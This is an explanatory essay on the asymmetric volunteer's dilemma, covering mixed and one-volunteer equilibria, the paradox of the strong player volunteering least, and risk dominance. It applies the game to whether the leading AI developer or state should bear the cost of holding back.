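# Asymmetric volunteer's dilemmas and whether the strongest player should bear restraint

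## The volunteer's dilemma when players differ

The volunteer's dilemma is a game in which one player's sacrifice benefits every player, and all lose if nobody makes one. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann formulated it in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) as a model of social traps. He connected it with what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each witness to an emergency is less inclined to help when there are more witnesses.

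In the asymmetric version of the game, the players' costs or benefits differ, whereas in the original all the players are alike. This raises the question of which player will act. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, gave the example of three bystanders, only one of whom can swim, who see someone drowning in a lake. The rules of the game do not settle who should jump in, even if each bystander reasons well about the others. In one standard solution the non-swimmers jump in, although most people would say the swimmer should.

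AI development can raise the same question. If several companies or countries share a risk of disaster that any one of them could reduce for everyone by holding back, each would prefer that a rival hold back instead.

### The payoffs

Each of N players either volunteers or does nothing. If at least one player volunteers, everybody gets a good worth U; if nobody does, everybody gets zero. Each volunteer gives up K, which is less than U, and extra volunteers add nothing to the good. A volunteer therefore ends up with U − K whatever the others do, while a player who does nothing gets U if someone else volunteers and zero otherwise.

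When players differ, each has its own U and its own K, but U must still exceed K for every player. This is a strong assumption in the lake example, because even the non-swimmers must prefer attempting a dangerous rescue themselves to watching the victim drown. The game excludes any bystander who would rather let the victim drown.

Setting the payoff to zero when the good is missing is only a convention. Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues (2019), in *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, give each player a separate payoff for that case, so the benefit is the difference between having the good and not having it. Avoided harm therefore counts just as a gain does. The biologist Marco Archetti (2009), in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, sets up the game in terms of avoided harm. Two animals notice a predator. An alarm call reduces the caller's payoff by c, and if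 neither calls, both suffer a larger damage a.

### As many equilibria as players

Game theorists look for Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where no player can gain by changing their action alone. The encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* gives two conditions: each player's action is the best one given what that player believes about the others, and these beliefs are correct. A player who picks one option for certain uses a pure strategy, while one who leaves it to chance, volunteering with some probability, uses a mixed strategy.

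In the lake example, any outcome in which exactly one bystander jumps is a pure-strategy equilibrium, and there are no others. The jumper would lose the good by staying on the bank, and the others would bear the cost of jumping without gaining anything. If nobody jumps, any one bystander could switch and get U − K instead of zero. If two or more jump, any of them could stay on the bank, save the cost and still see the victim rescued.

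There are three such outcomes at the lake, one for each bystander, and N in a game with N players. The economists Myatt and Wallace show in *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma* that the only condition is that the good be worth more to each player than the cost of volunteering. An outcome in which a non-swimmer struggles out to the victim while the swimmer looks on is therefore as much a Nash equilibrium as one in which the swimmer goes. The swimmer does best to stay put if sure that the non-swimmer will go, and the non-swimmer does best to go if sure that the swimmer will not. This is an equilibrium because both beliefs are correct and each player is responding to them in the best way.

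A table can show the whole game when there are two players. Suppose the rescue is worth 100 to both, and that jumping in reduces the swimmer's payoff by 40 and the non-swimmer's by 50. Diekmann used these numbers for one pair of players in his experiments. Each cell gives the swimmer's payoff first, then the non-swimmer's.

| | Non-swimmer volunteers | Non-swimmer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Swimmer volunteers** | 60, 50 | 60, 100 |
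| **Swimmer does nothing** | 100, 50 | 0, 0 |

The equilibria are the top right and bottom left cells, and the players disagree about which is better. The swimmer gets 60 in one and 100 in the other, while the non-swimmer gets 100 and 50. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, each wants the other to swerve, and both crash if neither does. Swerving corresponds to volunteering. (In the usual version, a driver who swerves does slightly better if the other swerves too, whereas a volunteer gets the same either way, but the equilibria are the same.) Archetti treats the two-player games as equivalent, and adds that a larger volunteer's dilemma is a collective game of chicken, in which one volunteer is enough for the whole group, rather than a set of separate two-player contests.

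### When everyone randomises

Players can also randomise. A mixed equilibrium is a stable outcome in which some players do so, and it is fully mixed if all of them do. With equal costs and benefits there is always exactly one fully mixed equilibrium, in which each player volunteers with probability

p = 1 − (K/U)^(1/(N−1)).

The formula follows because players are willing to choose at random only if both options give the same average payoff. Volunteering always gives U − K, so doing nothing must give U − K on average, which happens when the probability that all the others do nothing is K/U.

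Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, calculate how likely players are to volunteer when the cost of volunteering is half the benefit. In a pair, each player volunteers with probability 0.5, and the chance that at least one does is 0.75. In a group of five, each volunteers with probability 0.16, and the chance that at least one does falls to 0.58, so help is less likely when there are more potential helpers. Players who randomise also get no more on average than they would by simply volunteering.

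Identical players can understandably end up there, because nothing marks out one of them as the natural volunteer. When players are unequal, the difference between them can mark one out, provided they can tell who has the advantage.

### Strong and weak players

How well placed a player is to volunteer depends on the ratio of the cost of volunteering, K, to the benefit, U, and not on cost alone. Suppose a player thinks that, with probability x, nobody else will act. Volunteering gives that player U − K. Doing nothing gives U with probability 1 − x and zero otherwise, so its expected payoff is U(1 − x). Volunteering is therefore better whenever x is greater than K/U.

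The fraction K/U is the player's cost ratio, r, which lies between 0 and 1. Acting is worthwhile for a player when the chance that no one else will act is greater than r. In the table above, the swimmer's ratio is 0.4 and the non-swimmer's is 0.5, so the swimmer should jump once the chance that the other will stay put passes 40 per cent, and the non-swimmer should jump once it passes 50 per cent.

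The strong player is the one with the lowest cost ratio, and any player with a higher ratio is weak. A strong player in this sense need not be large, rich or capable.

The strong player also need not be the one with the lowest cost. Suppose two farms lie below a leaking dam, and either farmer can repair it alone. The repair would cost the upper farm 30 and the lower farm 60, because the lower farm has to bring its equipment further. If a flood would cost each farm 100, their ratios of cost to loss are 0.3 and 0.6, and the upper farm is the strong player. If the lower farm's land were more valuable, so that a flood would cost it 300, its ratio would fall to 0.2 and it would become the strong player, even though its repair would still cost twice as much as its neighbour's.

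Przepiorka and Diekmann instead call the player with the largest surplus, U minus K, the strongest. In their experiment all players had the same benefit, so both definitions picked out the same person. When benefits differ, the definitions can pick out different players. Suppose one player has a cost of 10 and a benefit of 50, which gives a ratio of 0.2 and a surplus of 40. Another has a cost of 100 and a benefit of 200, which gives a ratio of 0.5 and a surplus of 100. The second player is stronger by surplus, but the first should act on a smaller doubt about whether the other will.

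Another advantage of the ratio is that it does not depend on the units used for a player's payoffs, since there is no common scale for what a rescue is worth to different people. Kawagoe and colleagues first call the low-cost players strong, but then add the assumption that these players also get more benefit per unit of cost, which is the inverse of the cost ratio. Their results on who volunteers depend on that added assumption.

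### Holding back as volunteering

In the AI case, the players are companies or countries, and volunteering means holding back development or release. The public good is a lower risk of a disaster that would hit everyone. A player's cost is whatever it gives up by holding back, such as revenue, market position or, for a state, military advantage. Its benefit is what the lower risk is worth to it.

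*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms choosing how fast to develop, and shows how one firm's restraint can resemble a one-volunteer equilibrium. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and its likelihood depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of a safety threshold, which advances at a steady pace. Under the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the leading firm stops at a chosen distance above the threshold and waits until either the threshold or its rival catches up, while the other firm keeps racing. During this pause, the leader alone bears the cost of making both safer. The resemblance ends when the firms draw level, because both then hold back unless they are already too far above the threshold.

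*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern between two states that can race or pause. In one region of the model, the frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe and has a high chance of winning, while the laggard races because it hopes to overtake the frontrunner. The laggard's racing still risks catastrophe for both. The volunteer's dilemma assumes that one player's restraint is enough to protect everyone, which may not hold for AI development.

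Other writers model the race as a different game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe how two countries can get stuck accelerating although both would gain if they slowed down together. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) replies that this holds only if the chance of disaster is low. With a higher chance the race becomes a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to do whatever the other does. The practical difference lies in a player's best reply to its rival:

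| Game | Best reply if the rival races | Best reply if the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race |
| Stag hunt | Race | Hold back |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Hold back | Race |

Only in the volunteer's dilemma does a self-interested player have reason to hold back while its rival races on.

The leader, meaning the company or country with the most advanced systems, is not necessarily the strong player. A long lead can reduce what the leader loses by pausing, since it may be able to wait for a while and still be in front. But a leader may also have more to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits grow exponentially with its own capability, so the firm ahead forgoes more profit for each month it stands still. It also has more profit to lose in a disaster. Both halves of the ratio are therefore larger for the leader, and we can't tell from its lead alone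 which grows faster.

Suppose the leader would lose 60 by pausing and gain protection worth 100, while a smaller rival would lose 10 and gain protection worth 50. If the rival's pause would protect both firms, the rival is the strong player, because it has the lower ratio of loss to gain (0.2 against 0.6). But if the risk comes from whichever firm is in front, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause by the firm behind does not reduce it, and the two are no longer playing a volunteer's dilemma.

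### Two predictions

The swimmer at the lake is the strong player, but in the fully mixed equilibrium, where one exists, the swimmer is the bystander least likely to jump. Diekmann drew this conclusion himself and thought real people would hardly behave that way. Kawagoe and colleagues are slightly more sympathetic to the conclusion. They cite the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which two passers-by leave an injured man on the road and the man who stops is the one for whom helping is most burdensome.

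The opposite prediction is the strong-volunteer equilibrium, in which the swimmer goes in alone and the other two stay on the bank. The economist Thomas Schelling held that people who cannot talk to each other tend to settle on the outcome that stands out, which here is the one where the only swimmer goes in. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's formal theory of how to choose among equilibria selects the same outcome. A weak-volunteer equilibrium, with one non-swimmer in the water and the swimmer on the bank, is just as stable, but neither argument supports choosing it.

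If AI developers' situation fits the game, the developer with the lowest cost ratio is the least likely to hold back in the mixed equilibrium. In the strong-volunteer equilibrium, that developer holds back while all its rivals keep racing.

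## Why the strong player volunteers least when everyone randomises

In a fully mixed equilibrium, every player must be indifferent between volunteering and not volunteering. This condition alone makes the strong player the least likely to volunteer, which we can show using only the cost ratio and some multiplication.

### The derivation

A player does better by volunteering if the chance that everyone else will abstain (do nothing) is higher than the player's cost ratio, r, and better by abstaining if it is lower. The player is willing to randomise only when that chance equals r. For example, a player with a cost ratio of 0.2 randomises only if there is exactly a 20 per cent chance that everyone else will abstain.

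Now let q be the probability that this player abstains, and let Q be the probability that all the players do, so that nobody acts. The players choose independently, so Q equals q multiplied by the chance that all the others abstain. That chance is r, which means that Q = q × r, or

q = Q/r.

Q describes the whole group, so it is the same for every player. Players with smaller ratios must therefore have larger values of q, and the strong player, whose ratio is smallest, abstains most often.

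To find the actual probabilities we need Q. There is one equation of this form for each of the N players. Multiplying all the left-hand sides together gives the probability that everyone abstains, which is Q again. Multiplying the right-hand sides gives Q^N divided by the product of all the ratios. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

Q = (product of all N ratios)^(1/(N−1)).

Diekmann reached the same solution with calculus, and Kawagoe and colleagues proved that a game can have only one fully mixed equilibrium. If all the ratios are equal, the result reduces to the formula for identical players.

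With two players the exponent is 1, so Q is the product of the two ratios, and each player abstains with a probability equal to the other's ratio. If the strong player's ratio is 0.2 and the weak player's is 0.8, the strong player volunteers 20 per cent of the time and the weak player 80 per cent. Nobody acts in 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 per cent, of cases. In another 16 per cent both volunteer, and one of them wastes the effort. The weak player acts alone in 64 per cent of cases and the strong player in 4 per cent.

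Diekmann also applies the result to a price cartel in which one firm has broken the agreement. Any of the other firms can punish the offender at its own expense, and all of them benefit if one does. In the mixed equilibrium, the firm that can punish most cheaply is the least likely to do it. The same holds for a player whose ratio is low because it has an unusually large interest in the good. If punishing costs every firm the same but one depends on the agreed price more than the rest, that firm is the most likely to leave the punishment to others.

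### Guaranteed payoffs

Suppose that in the pair with ratios of 0.2 and 0.8 the good is worth 100 to each player. By volunteering, the strong player is sure of 80 and the weak player is sure of 20. These are their maximin payoffs, the most each can guarantee itself. The strong player will randomise only if abstaining also yields 80 on average, so the weak player must volunteer 80 per cent of the time. The weak player needs only 20 on average from abstaining, so the strong player must volunteer only 20 per cent of the time.

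Diekmann also explains the paradox through guaranteed payoffs, but his wording is slightly misleading. He writes that the strong player has to abstain more often to achieve its higher guaranteed payoff. By his own calculation, however, a player's average payoff in the mixed equilibrium does not depend on how often that player abstains. The strong player averages 80 because of how often the weak player volunteers.

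The reasoning extends to larger groups. For each player, the chance that at least one of the others acts must be 1 − r. This chance is highest for the strong player, whose r is lowest. Removing the strong player from the group would therefore leave a higher chance of rescue than removing a weak player, so the strong player must be less likely to volunteer than any weak player.

### When one player's cost falls

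In the mixed equilibrium, the swimmer attempts rescues no more often when they become easier for the swimmer. Suppose the non-swimmer has a ratio of 0.5 and the swimmer's ratio falls from 0.4 to 0.1, perhaps because somebody has left a rescue board that only a swimmer can use. With just these two at the lake, the equilibrium changes as follows.

| Swimmer's ratio | Swimmer volunteers | Non-swimmer volunteers | Nobody acts |
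|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 90% | 5% |

The swimmer behaves exactly as before. The board raises the chance of a rescue from 80 to 95 per cent, but only because the non-swimmer, who can't use the board, now jumps in nine times out of ten.

This happens because each player's probability of volunteering has to keep the other player indifferent between volunteering and abstaining. The non-swimmer's payoffs have not changed, so the swimmer's probability stays the same. The swimmer now loses less by volunteering, so abstaining has to become more attractive to the swimmer too, which happens only if the non-swimmer is more likely to act.

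Other two-player games have the same property. In a tennis example by the economist Eric Rasmusen, a server chooses between forehand and backhand and a receiver tries to anticipate the shot. *An Answer for the Self-test on Mixed Strategies* (Rasmusen, 1996) points out that changing one of the receiver's payoffs to 90 doesn't change the receiver's own probabilities, because the receiver chooses them to stop the server from profiting from a predictable shot. *Heterogeneous Players and Specialized Models* (Rasmusen, 1992) describes an American football captain who comes to dislike passing because he is jealous of the attention his pass receivers get. In equilibrium he passes as often as before, but the opposing team, knowing how he feels, defends against the pass less often.

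With three or more players the paradox gets stronger, because the player whose cost falls volunteers less. Suppose two of three bystanders are non-swimmers with ratios of 0.5, and the third's ratio falls from 0.5, where all three are alike, to 0.25.

| Third player's ratio | Third player volunteers | Each non-swimmer volunteers | Nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 29% | 35% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 37% | 32% |
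| 0.3 | 9% | 45% | 27% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 25% |

As before, the non-swimmers have to volunteer more to keep the third player indifferent. But each non-swimmer now has a companion who is also volunteering more, which makes staying on the bank more attractive. To keep the non-swimmers willing to randomise, the third player has to abstain more. The third player doesn't have to do this in a pair, because the non-swimmer has no companion.

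Kawagoe and colleagues prove a related result for groups of any size. If a weak player is replaced by a strong one, who has a lower cost of volunteering, every other player volunteers more. The newcomer volunteers less than the weak player did.

Political scientists disputed this feature of mixed equilibria around 1990. Tsebelis, in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, argued that it is a mistake to treat a decision against a thinking opponent like a decision about the weather. Rain does not respond when someone takes an umbrella, but police respond to drivers who speed, so in equilibrium a heavier fine changes how the police behave and not how often drivers speed. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, replied that this holds in some games but not in others, depending on how a player is linked to other players in a similar position. The volunteer's dilemma contains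 both cases. A player's own cost has no effect on that player's behaviour in a pair, but in a larger group a higher cost makes the player more likely to volunteer.

### Where the paradox ends

In the last row of the three-player table, the strong player never volunteers. If its ratio fell further, to 0.2, the formula would give an abstention probability of 1.12, which is impossible, so the fully mixed equilibrium would no longer exist.

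Since q = Q/r, each player's q is below 1 only if its ratio is greater than Q. The strong player, with the lowest ratio, is the first to fail this test. For one strong player and N − 1 equally weak ones, where N is at least 3, the condition works out as

strong ratio > (weak ratio)^((N−1)/(N−2)).

This is a special case of a condition that Kawagoe and colleagues derive for any number of strong players. A University of Toronto problem set on crime reporting includes the proof of a looser version as an exercise. In that version, some witnesses have one cost and the rest have another, and an equilibrium in which every witness randomises exists if the two costs are close enough.

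How close the players' ratios must be for a fully mixed equilibrium to exist depends on the size of the group. If the weak players have ratios of 0.5, the strong player's ratio must be above 0.25 in a group of three, 0.35 in a group of four, 0.40 in a group of five and 0.46 in a group of ten. In a pair, the equilibrium exists however far apart the ratios are. Diekmann illustrated the paradox with three bystanders at a lake, where it arises only if the swimmer is just moderately better placed than the others. If the non-swimmers' ratio is 0.5 and the swimmer's is 0.1, there is no equilibrium in which all three randomise.

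Diekmann's experiment included a five-player game that only just allows a fully mixed equilibrium. One strong player had a ratio of 0.4 and four weak players had ratios of 0.5. With those weak players, the strong player's ratio must be at least 0.397 for the equilibrium to exist. In that equilibrium, the strong player abstains 99.4 per cent of the time and each weak player about 80 per cent. Nobody acts in about 40 per cent of plays, and the strong player is the only volunteer in about one play in 400. With one more weak player, the minimum would rise to 0.42, above the strong player's 0.4, and the equilibrium would disappear.

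The reason is that each weak player can rely too heavily on the other weak players to volunteer. Suppose the strong player's ratio in the group of five were 0.3. The strong player would randomise only if the chance that all four weak players abstain were 30 per cent, which means each would abstain about 74 per cent of the time. A weak player would then see a chance of only about 40 per cent that the other three weak players all abstain. It needs a 50 per cent chance that nobody else volunteers before volunteering is worthwhile, so it would abstain for certain, even if the strong player never volunteered.

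When several players are strong, whether a fully mixed equilibrium exists depends on the number of weak players. If there is only one, a fully mixed equilibrium always exists, however many strong players there are. In *Cost asymmetry and incomplete information in a volunteer's dilemma experiment*, Healy and Pate (2018) used groups of six, with three players at a ratio of 0.2 and three at 0.6, and noted that no fully mixed equilibrium exists in such a group. With three weak players at 0.6, it would require the strong players' ratio to be above 0.46. At 0.2, the formula gives each strong player a probability of abstaining of 1.4, which is impossible.

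### When only some players randomise

Partly mixed equilibria can exist even when the fully mixed one does not. In these, at least two players randomise and the rest always abstain. No player always volunteers, because the others would then always abstain and nobody would randomise.

The same formula applies to the players who randomise as if they were the whole group. An onlooker is content to abstain as long as the chance that nobody acts is below the onlooker's own ratio. In the group of five with ratios of 0.4 and 0.5, the strong player can randomise with any number of the weak players.

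| Weak players who randomise with the strong player | Strong player volunteers | Each of these weak players volunteers | Nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 21% | 37% | 32% |
| 3 | 8% | 26% | 37% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 20% | 40% |

The last row shows the fully mixed equilibrium. In each of the other rows, the remaining weak players do not volunteer, because they would do so only if the chance that nobody else volunteers were above 50 per cent.

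Kawagoe and colleagues show that whenever a strong player and a weak player both randomise, the strong one volunteers less. This comparison excludes weak players who never volunteer, such as three of the four in the top row of the table. In that row, the strong player volunteers 50 per cent of the time, which is less than the one weak player who randomises but well above the weak players' average of 15 per cent. The strong player is the least likely to volunteer only when every weak player randomises.

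In some equilibria the order reverses, and every strong player volunteers more often than every weak one. In the groups of six that Healy and Pate studied, there is an equilibrium in which only the three low-cost players randomise. Each of them volunteers with probability 0.55, so the probability that nobody acts is 0.09. The three high-cost players never volunteer, because 0.09 is far below their ratio of 0.6. Healy and Pate treat this equilibrium as the more intuitive prediction for their experiment.

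In another kind of equilibrium, the weak players randomise and the strong player never volunteers. Kawagoe and colleagues list this among the equilibria of every game with one strong and two weak players, but it needs a further condition. If both weak players have ratios of 0.5, each abstains half the time, and the chance that neither acts is 25 per cent. A strong player with a ratio of 0.4 will accept that risk, but one with a ratio of 0.1 would volunteer, so the equilibrium would not hold. The strong player's ratio must be above 0.25, as in the fully mixed equilibrium of three players.

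A large advantage for the strong player therefore removes most of the mixed equilibria. When the strong player's ratio is 0.4 and the weak players' ratio is 0.5, the group of five has 31 equilibria, because any one player can volunteer alone and any larger set of players can randomise. If the strong player's ratio falls to 0.1, only nine remain. In five of them, one player volunteers with certainty and the others never do. In the other four, the strong player and one weak player randomise, with the strong player volunteering 50 per cent of the time and the weak player 90 per cent.

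### Whether to expect this behaviour

Diekmann found such predictions hard to believe, as others had before him. He cites Wittman's *Counter-intuitive results in game theory* (1985), which criticises what mixed equilibria imply in games with two players and two options. But the predictions could still be right. Tsebelis's point about the weather applies here, because the intuition that the swimmer will be more active when rescue is easier assumes that the other bystanders' behaviour is fixed.

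Kawagoe and colleagues add that the prediction has some support in everyday life, because after natural disasters many volunteers come from far away, at greater expense than people nearby would face. This is weak evidence because, as the researchers also mention, many of these volunteers have been disaster victims themselves. Such volunteers may care more about the outcome, so their ratios could be low despite the long journey.

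Another objection is that players have no reason to randomise with the equilibrium probabilities. In a mixed equilibrium each player is indifferent between volunteering and abstaining, so a player who is supposed to volunteer 20 per cent of the time would lose nothing by always or never volunteering. The economist Gordon Tullock asked why such a player would choose exactly the right probability. It matters only because it helps keep the other players indifferent, which no player has a reason to care about.

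Rasmusen replied to Tullock that nobody has to randomise, as long as each player's choice looks random to the others. A football captain could pass whenever the number of seconds left on the clock is even. A defence that doesn't know his rule faces the same problem as if he had tossed a coin. Osborne (2004), in *An introduction to game theory*, offers another interpretation, in which the probabilities are shares of a population. For example, twenty per cent of the people in the strong position might always volunteer, and the rest never.

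John Harsanyi proposed a third answer in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* (1973). He supposed that small circumstances that the other players cannot see tip each player towards one option. Suppose the strong player's ratio varies evenly between 0.19 and 0.21 from one occasion to the next, the weak player's varies evenly between 0.79 and 0.81, and each knows only its own exact figure. In equilibrium, the strong player volunteers whenever its ratio is below about 0.194, and the weak player whenever its ratio is below about 0.806. The strong player therefore volunteers about 19 per cent of the time and the weak player about 81 per cent, and to an observer both seem to randomise although neither does.

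In this example, the paradox arises only from the difference in costs that both players know about. A strong player whose cost happens to be lower than usual, without the other player knowing it, is more likely to volunteer, as common sense suggests.

These answers explain how people could behave as the mixed equilibrium requires, but not why they would want to. Players who randomise average no more than they could have guaranteed themselves by volunteering. Game theorists call such an equilibrium unprofitable. Diekmann credits Holler (1990), in *The unprofitability of mixed-strategy equilibria in two-person games*, with showing that mixed equilibria are always unprofitable when two players have two options each. This need not hold in larger games, but it does in the volunteer's dilemma with any number of players.

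A cautious player might therefore prefer to volunteer. According to Seven (2026), in *Maximin vs Nash*, Harsanyi thought it more rational in unprofitable games to choose the option with the best guaranteed payoff. The usual reply is that if all the players followed this advice, they would all volunteer, and each could then do better by staying on the bank. So a player who is sure that the others are cautious should not volunteer. But a player who has no idea what the others will do gets little help from this reply, and may reasonably take the guaranteed payoff.

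The objection that seems hardest to answer is that players in the volunteer's dilemma can do better than randomise. Tsebelis confined his argument to games with no equilibrium in pure strategies, and Rasmusen's football game is one of these. The captain has to be unpredictable because his opponents gain whenever they guess right. A bystander at the lake has no such conflict with the others. If the swimmer, with a ratio of 0.2, always volunteers, the swimmer still gets 80 and the payoff of a non-swimmer with a ratio of 0.8 rises from 20 to 100. If the non-swimmer always volunteers instead, the non-swimmer still gets 20 and the swimmer's payoff rises from 80 to 100. Either way, one player does better than when both randomise, and neither does worse.

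The mixed equilibrium is also unstable if people adjust to what they see. Suppose many such pairs meet, and the share of non-swimmers who volunteer drifts from 80 up to 85 per cent. Swimmers now do better by abstaining. As more of them abstain, non-swimmers do better by volunteering, and play moves towards the weak-volunteer equilibrium. If the share instead drifts down to 75 per cent, swimmers do better by volunteering, non-swimmers respond by abstaining, and play moves towards the strong-volunteer equilibrium. Myatt and Wallace use gradual adjustment to choose among the one-volunteer equilibria, and find that the eventual volunteer need not be the player with the lowest cost.

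## Why the strong player may be the one who acts alone

Any player can be the lone volunteer in an equilibrium, but several theories of how people choose among equilibria favour the strong player. In two models of gradual adjustment, the lone volunteer is sometimes a weak player instead.

### Who gains and who pays

Suppose again that the good is worth 100 to each of two players and that volunteering costs the strong player 20 and the weak player 80.

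| Equilibrium | Strong player gets | Weak player gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong player volunteers | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Weak player volunteers | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Both randomise | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Adding the payoffs makes sense only if both are in the same unit, such as money. When the benefits are equal, the total payoffs of the one-volunteer equilibria differ only by the volunteer's cost, so the group does best when the strong player volunteers. But the players wouldn't both want to switch from the weak-volunteer equilibrium to the strong-volunteer one, because the switch would reduce the strong player's payoff by 20.

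The strong player gets 80 when it volunteers alone and also when both players randomise, because randomising in equilibrium gives it the same average payoff as volunteering. In a group of any size, moving from the fully mixed equilibrium to the strong-volunteer equilibrium therefore leaves the strong player's payoff unchanged and raises each weak player's payoff from U − K to U. The strong player is worse off only compared with outcomes in which weak players provide the good without its help.

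Diekmann nevertheless describes strong players in this role as "exploited" by the weak. His point is that the strong player gets more than the weak one when both randomise (80 against 20), but less when it volunteers alone (80 against 100). Whether the word fits depends on the standard of comparison, and the payoffs can't determine which standard is fair. "Exploited" is reasonable if the standard is what the other player gets, but less apt if it is what the strong player could secure without anyone's help, which is also 80.

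The weak player's gain is less secure. By abstaining, it gives up a guaranteed 20 and gets 100 if the strong player acts, or nothing if the strong player doesn't. This is a good bet as long as the strong player volunteers more than 20 per cent of the time. But Diekmann warns that all the players who abstain may lose if the strong player refuses to be the "rational hero".

In a larger group, having exactly one volunteer can matter far more than who it is. In Diekmann's group of five, the good is worth 100 to each player, and volunteering costs the strong player 40 and each weak player 50. The group's total payoff is 460 if the strong player volunteers alone and 450 if a weak player does. In the fully mixed equilibrium, the expected total is only 260.

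When benefits differ, the strong player may not be the cheapest volunteer. At the leaking dam, the lower farm is the strong player when a flood would cost it 300 and its neighbour 100. But repairing the dam would cost the lower farm 60 and the upper farm 30, so the two farms together would save 30 if the upper farm did the work.

### A difference that everyone can see

Players who cannot talk to each other may all see which outcome would burden the group least and still not know whether the others will act on it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that people look for a clue they expect the others to notice too. Identical players have no such clue. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* gives the example of a group that has lost property to a thief. Any member can take on the burden of punishing the thief and recover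 the property for everyone, but if the members are all alike, each may wait for someone else and the group may never get it back. When the burden is lighter for one member, Diekmann argues, that difference is the clue, and the members will expect the strongest to act.

A clue of this kind helps only if it singles out one player and gives that player, rather than the others, a reason to act. If one swimmer and one non-swimmer are at the lake, being unable to swim is just as distinctive as being able to, but the clue points to the swimmer because the rescue would be easier for them. If there are two equally good swimmers and one non-swimmer, this difference rules out the non-swimmer but doesn't determine which swimmer should go.

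The clues can also conflict. At the dam, one farm has the lower repair cost and the other has more to lose. Both farmers can see this, but neither can be sure which fact the other will treat as decisive.

### Risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) selects an equilibrium by calculation instead of by searching for clues. One of its criteria favours an equilibrium that every player prefers, but this doesn't settle the volunteer's dilemma, because each player would rather somebody else volunteered. The other, risk dominance, favours the equilibrium where players lose more by deviating. In a two-player game, this is the equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating.

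With costs of 20 for the strong player and 80 for the weak player, either player would lose 80 by switching alone in the strong-volunteer equilibrium. Nobody would provide the good if the strong player abstained, and the weak player would bear the cost of a good it was already getting if it volunteered. In the weak-volunteer equilibrium, either player would lose only 20 by switching alone. The product of the two losses is therefore 6,400 in the first equilibrium and 400 in the second. With costs of 40 and 50, the products are much closer, at 3,000 and 2,000.

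| Costs | Losses if the strong player is the volunteer | Losses if the weak player is the volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 80 | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | 20 × 20 = 400 |
| 40 and 50 | 60 × 50 = 3,000 | 50 × 40 = 2,000 |

In general, with S for the strong player and W for the weak one, the strong-volunteer equilibrium is risk-dominant if

(U_S − K_S) × K_W > (U_W − K_W) × K_S.

Dividing both sides by U_S × U_W gives (1 − r_S) × r_W > (1 − r_W) × r_S, which simplifies to r_W > r_S. This is always true because the strong player is defined as the one with the lower cost ratio. Kawagoe and colleagues prove that, in a pair, risk dominance therefore always favours the strong player as the volunteer.

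Because only the ratios matter, risk dominance can select an outcome that costs the group more. At the dam, the product is 240 × 30 = 7,200 if the lower farm does the repair and 70 × 60 = 4,200 if the upper farm does, so risk dominance selects the lower farm.

The products of the losses also measure how uncertain the players can be about each other and still reach each equilibrium. A strong player with a ratio of 0.2 should volunteer if it thinks the chance that the weak player will abstain is between 20 and 100 per cent, which is 80 per cent of the possible range. A weak player with a ratio of 0.8 should abstain if it thinks the chance that the strong player will abstain is between zero and 80 per cent, which is also 80 per cent of the range. So 64 per cent of the combinations of beliefs lead to the strong player volunteering alone, and by the same reasoning only 4 per cent lead to the weak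 player doing so. These shares are the products 6,400 and 400 divided by 10,000.

Harsanyi and Selten turn the comparison into an all-or-nothing prediction, which is harder to accept. Their solution cannot depend on how the players are numbered, so two players with costs of 50 must behave alike, and each volunteers half the time. If one player's cost falls to 49, the products are 2,550 and 2,450, so the theory predicts that this player will always volunteer and the other never will. Such a small difference seems unlikely to change people's behaviour so much.

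In pairs, a model in which players make errors leads to the same equilibrium, but without the sudden jump. In this model, called quantal response equilibrium, players choose better options more often but sometimes err, and expect others to err too. Kawagoe and colleagues cite a result by Turocy (2005) that, in games with two players and two options, play follows a path to the risk-dominant equilibrium if players begin by choosing completely at random and their errors gradually shrink. While the errors are still large, a small difference in costs changes behaviour only slightly.

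### From two players to many

An early result for larger groups comes from a theorem about firms deciding whether to enter a market. Selten and Güth (1979), in *Equilibrium point selection in a class of market entry games*, applied Harsanyi and Selten's approach to these decisions. According to Diekmann, they concluded that the firms with the lowest entry costs enter. Volunteering is like entering a market with room for only one firm, where a firm gains by entering if no other firm does but loses its entry cost if another is already there.

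In the volunteer's dilemma, the theorem implies that the player with the lowest cost volunteers alone if all players value the good equally and no two have the same cost. It therefore doesn't cover the simplest case, one strong player among several equally weak ones. Selten sent Diekmann a proof sketch for this case. Any two equilibria with a single volunteer differ in the actions of only two players, so comparing them reduces to a two-player game. The equilibrium in which the strong player volunteers wins each of its comparisons, so the theory selects it.

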